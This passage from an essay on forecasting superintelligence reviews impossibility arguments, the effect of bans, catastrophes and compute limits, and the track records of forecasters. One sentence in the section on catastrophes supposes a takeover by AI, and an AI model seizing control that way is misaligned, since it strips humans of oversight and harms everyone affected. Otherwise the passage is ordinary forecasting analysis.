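In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to the first edition, Rapaport (2023) objects that they rule out only the kinds of mathematics now in use. They would need to show that no other kind could work, and he doubts that they have considered every possibility. For example, he names several kinds of logic that a computer can carry out but that are missing from their list of three. He also questions whether an exact copy is needed, since a self-driving car only has to be as safe as a human driver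 to replace one, not provably safe.

Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, makes a similar point with hurricanes. Nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can build a model that behaves like a typical hurricane. Copying a particular person's mind might require the precision of a to-the-minute forecast, while building an AGI requires at most a model that behaves like a typical mind. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that people cope with an unpredictable world in a way that no model can. Simon answers that people cope with hurricanes rather badly, and that their best tools for coping are computer models.

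These arguments don't justify assigning a high probability to impossibility. In 2021 Davidson assigned it 10% in his central estimate and 20% in his low one. AI has since done many things that people then considered distant, which is a good reason to lower that probability for AGI. Superintelligence is a bit different, because human brains prove that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but nothing in nature proves that intelligence far beyond that level is possible.

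### A ceiling near human ability

AI might also stall at about the level of the people whose work it learns from, though it clearly didn't in chess and Go. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander gives a 75% chance that AI will take less than ten years to go from matching human workers to surpassing the top geniuses. The remaining 25% includes both longer waits and the possibility that AI never surpasses them.

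A year of mediocre contest results turned out to be poor evidence that AI forecasting had reached a ceiling. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that an AI system came 37th of 551 in the Metaculus Cup in summer 2025. One came 23rd of 539 that autumn, and another came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Among the people who answered most of the questions, the AI ranked in the lower half every time. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, AFP reported the following month, though luck plays a part in any single contest.

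Some tasks limit how well anyone can do them. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful child, and even a perfect forecaster can't predict a fair coin. The AI Futures Project's definition of ASI requires AI to lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional at "virtually all cognitive tasks", and some fields may not have that much room for improvement. A strict judge could then deny forever that ASI exists, even if AI had surpassed everyone in science, engineering and strategy. The word "virtually" allows some exceptions, but a forecaster who expects a strict judge should lower their probability of ASI within a century for that reason alone.

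### Bans, catastrophes and an end to growth in computing

Even if superintelligence is possible, people could decide not to build it. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that superintelligence is just a matter of time, since no barrier exists in principle and political barriers won't appear automatically. A deliberate ban could still prevent it, but only if the ban lasted. A worldwide ban has only a 13% chance of lasting a century if its risk of collapse is 2% a year, and a 61% chance if the risk is 0.5%. A forecaster who gives such a ban a 30% chance of starting in time would therefore subtract 4 to 18 percentage points from the probability of superintelligence within a century. The ban would probably also get harder to enforce, since better algorithms and cheaper chips would let smaller groups do the banned research.

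A war or a depression would probably only delay superintelligence, which matters little over a hundred years. To prevent it, a catastrophe would have to end technological civilisation or set it back by generations before superintelligence arrived. Suppose that each year superintelligence has a 2% chance of arriving and such a catastrophe has a 0.2% chance of happening. Over a century, the catastrophe alone would have an 18% chance of happening, but it would lower the chance of superintelligence only from 87% to 81%, because superintelligence would usually come first. The two risks may be connected, however. One of Samotsvety's forecasters noted that more advanced AI could raise the risk of catastrophe, for example if governments used it in the command of nuclear weapons. A takeover by AI might not prevent superintelligence, since the AI might well go on to build something more capable.

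The supply of computing power could also stop growing. The AI Futures Project says AI companies might soon reach limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. But even slow growth compounds over a century. At 3% a year, computing power grows 19-fold in a hundred years, at 5% about 130-fold and at 10% almost 14,000-fold. Algorithms would presumably improve as well. A shortage of computing power would therefore delay superintelligence until 2126 only if growth stopped almost completely and better algorithms could not make up for the shortage.

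### How "never" limits the figure

All these possibilities put an upper limit on the forecast:

chance within a century = (1 − chance of never) × chance by 2126 if it ever arrives

Two of Samotsvety's eight forecasters gave AGI a 78% and an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, but only an 80–90% chance of ever arriving, because a catastrophe might prevent it. Neither could name a year by which AGI would be 90% likely, and another thousand years would have added at most 12 percentage points to their forecasts for 2100.

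The next table combines a chance of "never" with a constant hazard rate for the cases in which superintelligence is going to happen.

| Chance of never | Hazard rate of 1% a year | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 87% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% | 78% | 89% |
| 20% | 51% | 69% | 80% |
| 40% | 38% | 52% | 60% |

If superintelligence is ever going to arrive and has a 5% chance of doing so each year, the chance that it arrives within a century is almost exactly one minus the chance that it never does. For someone who expects fast progress, estimating the chance that it never arrives is therefore more useful than refining the estimate of pace. At 1% a year, both matter about equally.

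Forecasts for AGI already allow for catastrophes and bans before AGI, unless they explicitly exclude them, but they don't allow for a limit on AI capability just above AGI. If AGI arrives by 2100, at least 26 years remain before the hundred-year deadline, which is close to the thirty years that Müller and Bostrom asked about. The median answers to their question ranged from 50% to 90%, depending on the group. Multiplying these by the forecasts of 75–90% for AGI by 2100 gives a range of 38% to 81%. The range should be somewhat higher, because AGI could also arrive after 2100 and most of the earlier dates leave much more than thirty years. The lower end also depends on a handful of answers from 2012 and 2013, before AI could write a coherent paragraph, so a figure in the upper half of the range, or a little above it, is easier to defend today.

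## How far can these forecasts be trusted?

Nobody can check a forecast for 2126 yet, but many of the same people have predicted what AI would do within a year or two, and some of those predictions can now be checked. Where they were wrong about AI's abilities, it was mostly because progress was faster than predicted. That record is much weaker evidence about when superintelligence might arrive than about short-term progress.

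### Predictions for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, about where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI later scored the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish.

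| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing bugs in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
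| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, apart from the one for Cybench, which tests hacking. Some respondents had expected companies not to publish high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny. The median forecaster also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. A single event given a 30% chance is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but Epoch AI found that many respondents had specifically doubted that AI could help non-experts make such weapons.

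The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Many respondents expected it to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that doesn't explain the whole error. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion.

Nobody can score the matching survey for 2026 until the year ends. The nearest thing to a result is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares 18 months of forecasts with events up to October. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in August 2025 and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. Most panellists predicted less, but the best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI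 and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

The forecasts for mathematics were even further off. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year.

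Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well on other subjects keep underestimating it. AI systems that now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions underestimate it too. Some experts disagree that there is an anomaly to explain, and Todd's account of his own errors may support them. He says his early forecasts were too low largely because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have been too low on mathematics, coding and revenue at once, so one wrong guess about the trend may explain a long list of misses.

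Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and he found that some were right. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and it hasn't had much. His own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

A forecaster's record is hard to judge without knowing how likely each prediction was thought to be. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That would be a poor result for predictions made with 90% confidence, but an impressive one for predictions considered unlikely to come true.

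### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which supplied some of the forecasts for 2100, also included questions with short deadlines. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to the actual outcomes of the four AI questions.

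| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. But both groups were far too optimistic about green technology, so they do not underestimate technology in general. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

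Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot but didn't beat extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Still, the result supports the AI Futures Project's decision to build its models around trends, at least for the next year or two.

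### How *AI 2027* has held up

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most scenarios because it gives numbers month by month. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised this to about 75% in a note added in July. The group's August update gave 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them.

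The February figure depends a good deal on the averaging method, which gives equal weight to each category of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 are about computing power. The comparison also relied on partly subjective estimates of what actually happened. For example, the evaluators believed that no company had trained a much larger model than GPT-4.5 by the end of 2025, but said they were extremely uncertain.

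The scenario overestimated some developments. It predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It gave its fictional company, OpenBrain, a lead of three to nine months, while Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real lead among American companies at two months or less. It also predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have consolidated the country's AI companies and made computing power a high priority, but there was no sign of this in August. The forecasters called their forecast of public concern about AI their biggest error, though they suspected they had chosen a poor survey question to measure it.

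By contrast, the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that its leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that time.

The measure most relevant to superintelligence is how much AI speeds up AI research, and its grades have been unstable. In August it was well behind the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the group put a closely related measure, AI's effect on the overall pace of progress, five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasters had little evidence on the question until METR's assessment, so the shift reflects a change in their views rather than an equally large change in AI over those three months.

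A good grade so far is also little evidence for the most contentious part of *AI 2027*. Up to 2026, the scenario mostly continues existing trends. Its distinctive prediction is that automated coding leads to superintelligence within a year, and nobody can test that until a company has automated its coding. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that this step would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their estimate allows for slower growth in computing power and staff. Simply slowing the scenario to 65% of its pace would have given late 2027 to mid-2029.

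### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the median dates for AGI that Kokotajlo and Lifland held over several years. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported in its next update.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
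|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In December 2025 the group's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. The forecasters' own medians for AGI moved less. Several newspapers made the change look bigger by comparing 2027, the most likely year in *AI 2027*, with the new model's date on its median settings, which were Lifland's. His dates were later than Kokotajlo's. The dates moved earlier in the first quarter of 2026, barely changed in August, and in November returned to about where the scenario had put them.

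Some change in a forecaster's dates is a good sign, because keeping the same dates through two years of surprising news would mean ignoring it. Dates also tend to get later as time passes without AGI. Someone who gives AGI the same chance of arriving every year has to move their median a year later each year. But Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later in the nine months after April 2025, so the passage of time explains only part of the change.

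The group's reasons for its early 2026 revisions included faster progress in coding and the rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue, and its main reason in November was METR's assessment. The December revision is harder to defend as a response to evidence, because most of it came from better modelling that the forecasters could in principle have done before they published *AI 2027*. According to the AI Futures Project, a major reason for that revision was that they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate the work. Eleven months later, METR's assessment pointed to a much larger speed-up than their model had predicted. The new model corrected real errors in the old one, but its estimate of this speed-up seems to have been less accurate.

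Kokotajlo's and Lifland's personal judgment was not clearly better than the model. In December, Kokotajlo felt that automated coding couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model's later dates. Lifland was pleased that in April he had forecast 2030 for a slightly stronger coding milestone, when the model then gave December 2028. But by November 2026 he expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can do much more than code, during 2027.

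There is a rough mathematical test for overreaction. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event probability p, then the squares of all their later changes, up to the day the answer is known, should add up on average to

p × (1 − p)

In August, Kokotajlo reportedly gave TED-AI a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The squares of his later changes to that probability should add up, on average, to about 0.23 × 0.77, or 0.18. If he then moved to 35%, the bottom of the group's November range, that change contributes only 0.12², or 0.014. If he moved to 65%, it contributes 0.42², or 0.18, which is the whole expected total in one step, with more than a year of news still to come. One such jump proves little, because the formula gives only an average, but a forecaster who made one every few months would be reacting too strongly.

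Both criticisms of the group, that it merely follows the news and that its method is unstable, are partly true. It publishes its reasons and admits its mistakes, which is why outsiders can criticise it in such detail. But modelling choices have changed its forecast dates by years, so anyone using the next forecast should allow for another revision of that size.

### Why a good record may not carry over

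Superintelligence hasn't arrived, so we can score only forecasts whose dates have passed. Those forecasts, such as Good's guess of 2000 and Moravec's of 2010 for AGI, were too early. A forecast that is too late can't be proved wrong until the event happens, so the record so far may make sceptics look better than they deserve.

Accuracy over a year or two doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and how much long-term risk they saw. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. This makes sense if forecasters disagree about what benchmarks mean. Erdil and Lifland, for example, could both expect a high score on the same test, yet Erdil would put AGI much later because he thinks the test leaves out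 most of what matters. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

Forecasters also influence each other. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because an argument by Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, had convinced him. Lifland moved his from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, partly, he thinks, because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted such people's views. Learning from well-informed colleagues is sensible, but their later agreement isn't much extra evidence. If n forecasters are equally reliable and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging

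n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. Even a thousand of them would be worth only two.

People at AI companies have a financial stake in AI, but their forecasts haven't been the least accurate so far. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Superforecasters, who have no such stake, underestimated progress by more. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is a harder test. Greenblatt, in his analysis for Redwood Research, gave it about a 6% chance. If he is right, company leaders may be reliable when they predict the next set of benchmark scores but not when they predict AI that can replace people.

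Some of the best evidence is also private. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking whether the forecasters who relied on METR's assessment gave it the right weight.

### How much one surprising report should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. A research group then reports that AI has greatly accelerated progress at a leading company. She thinks a sound investigation would find such an acceleration 60% of the time if TED-AI will arrive by then, and 10% of the time if it won't. The finding is therefore six times as likely in the first case, so her odds rise from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 60%.

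But the report may be wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that something has gone badly wrong with it, such as an unreliable scale or exaggerated answers from staff, and that a flawed report would announce a large acceleration 30% of the time whatever the truth. The chance of seeing this report is then

if TED-AI is coming by the end of 2027: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%

if it isn't: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%

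The report is now only about 3.2 times as likely in the first case, so her probability rises to 44%, still more than double what it was.

| Her trust in the report before reading it | New probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60% |
| 90% | 54% |
| 70% | 44% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 30% | 29% |

Her estimate should be lower than 48%, the figure she would get by moving 70% of the way from 20% to 60%. A surprising result is also a reason to doubt the report, so her trust in it falls from 70% to 61% after she reads it.

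A second report with the same strengths and weaknesses would raise her probability from 44% to 72% only if its data and possible errors were independent of the first report's. Another analysis of the same figures from the same company wouldn't count. In the weeks after METR's assessment, Cotra, Davidson, Tadepalli, and Lifland and colleagues published work based on it. Their arguments can help her decide how far to trust METR's finding and what it implies, but she shouldn't raise her probability each time she reads another of these analyses.

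The report would have surprised her less if she had already taken the companies' own statements into account, as Mowshowitz thinks people should have done before METR's assessment. Suppose she had thought a sound investigation had a 90% chance of finding the acceleration if TED-AI was coming by the end of 2027, and a 60% chance if it wasn't. With the same 70% trust, the report would then raise her estimate only from 20% to about 26%.
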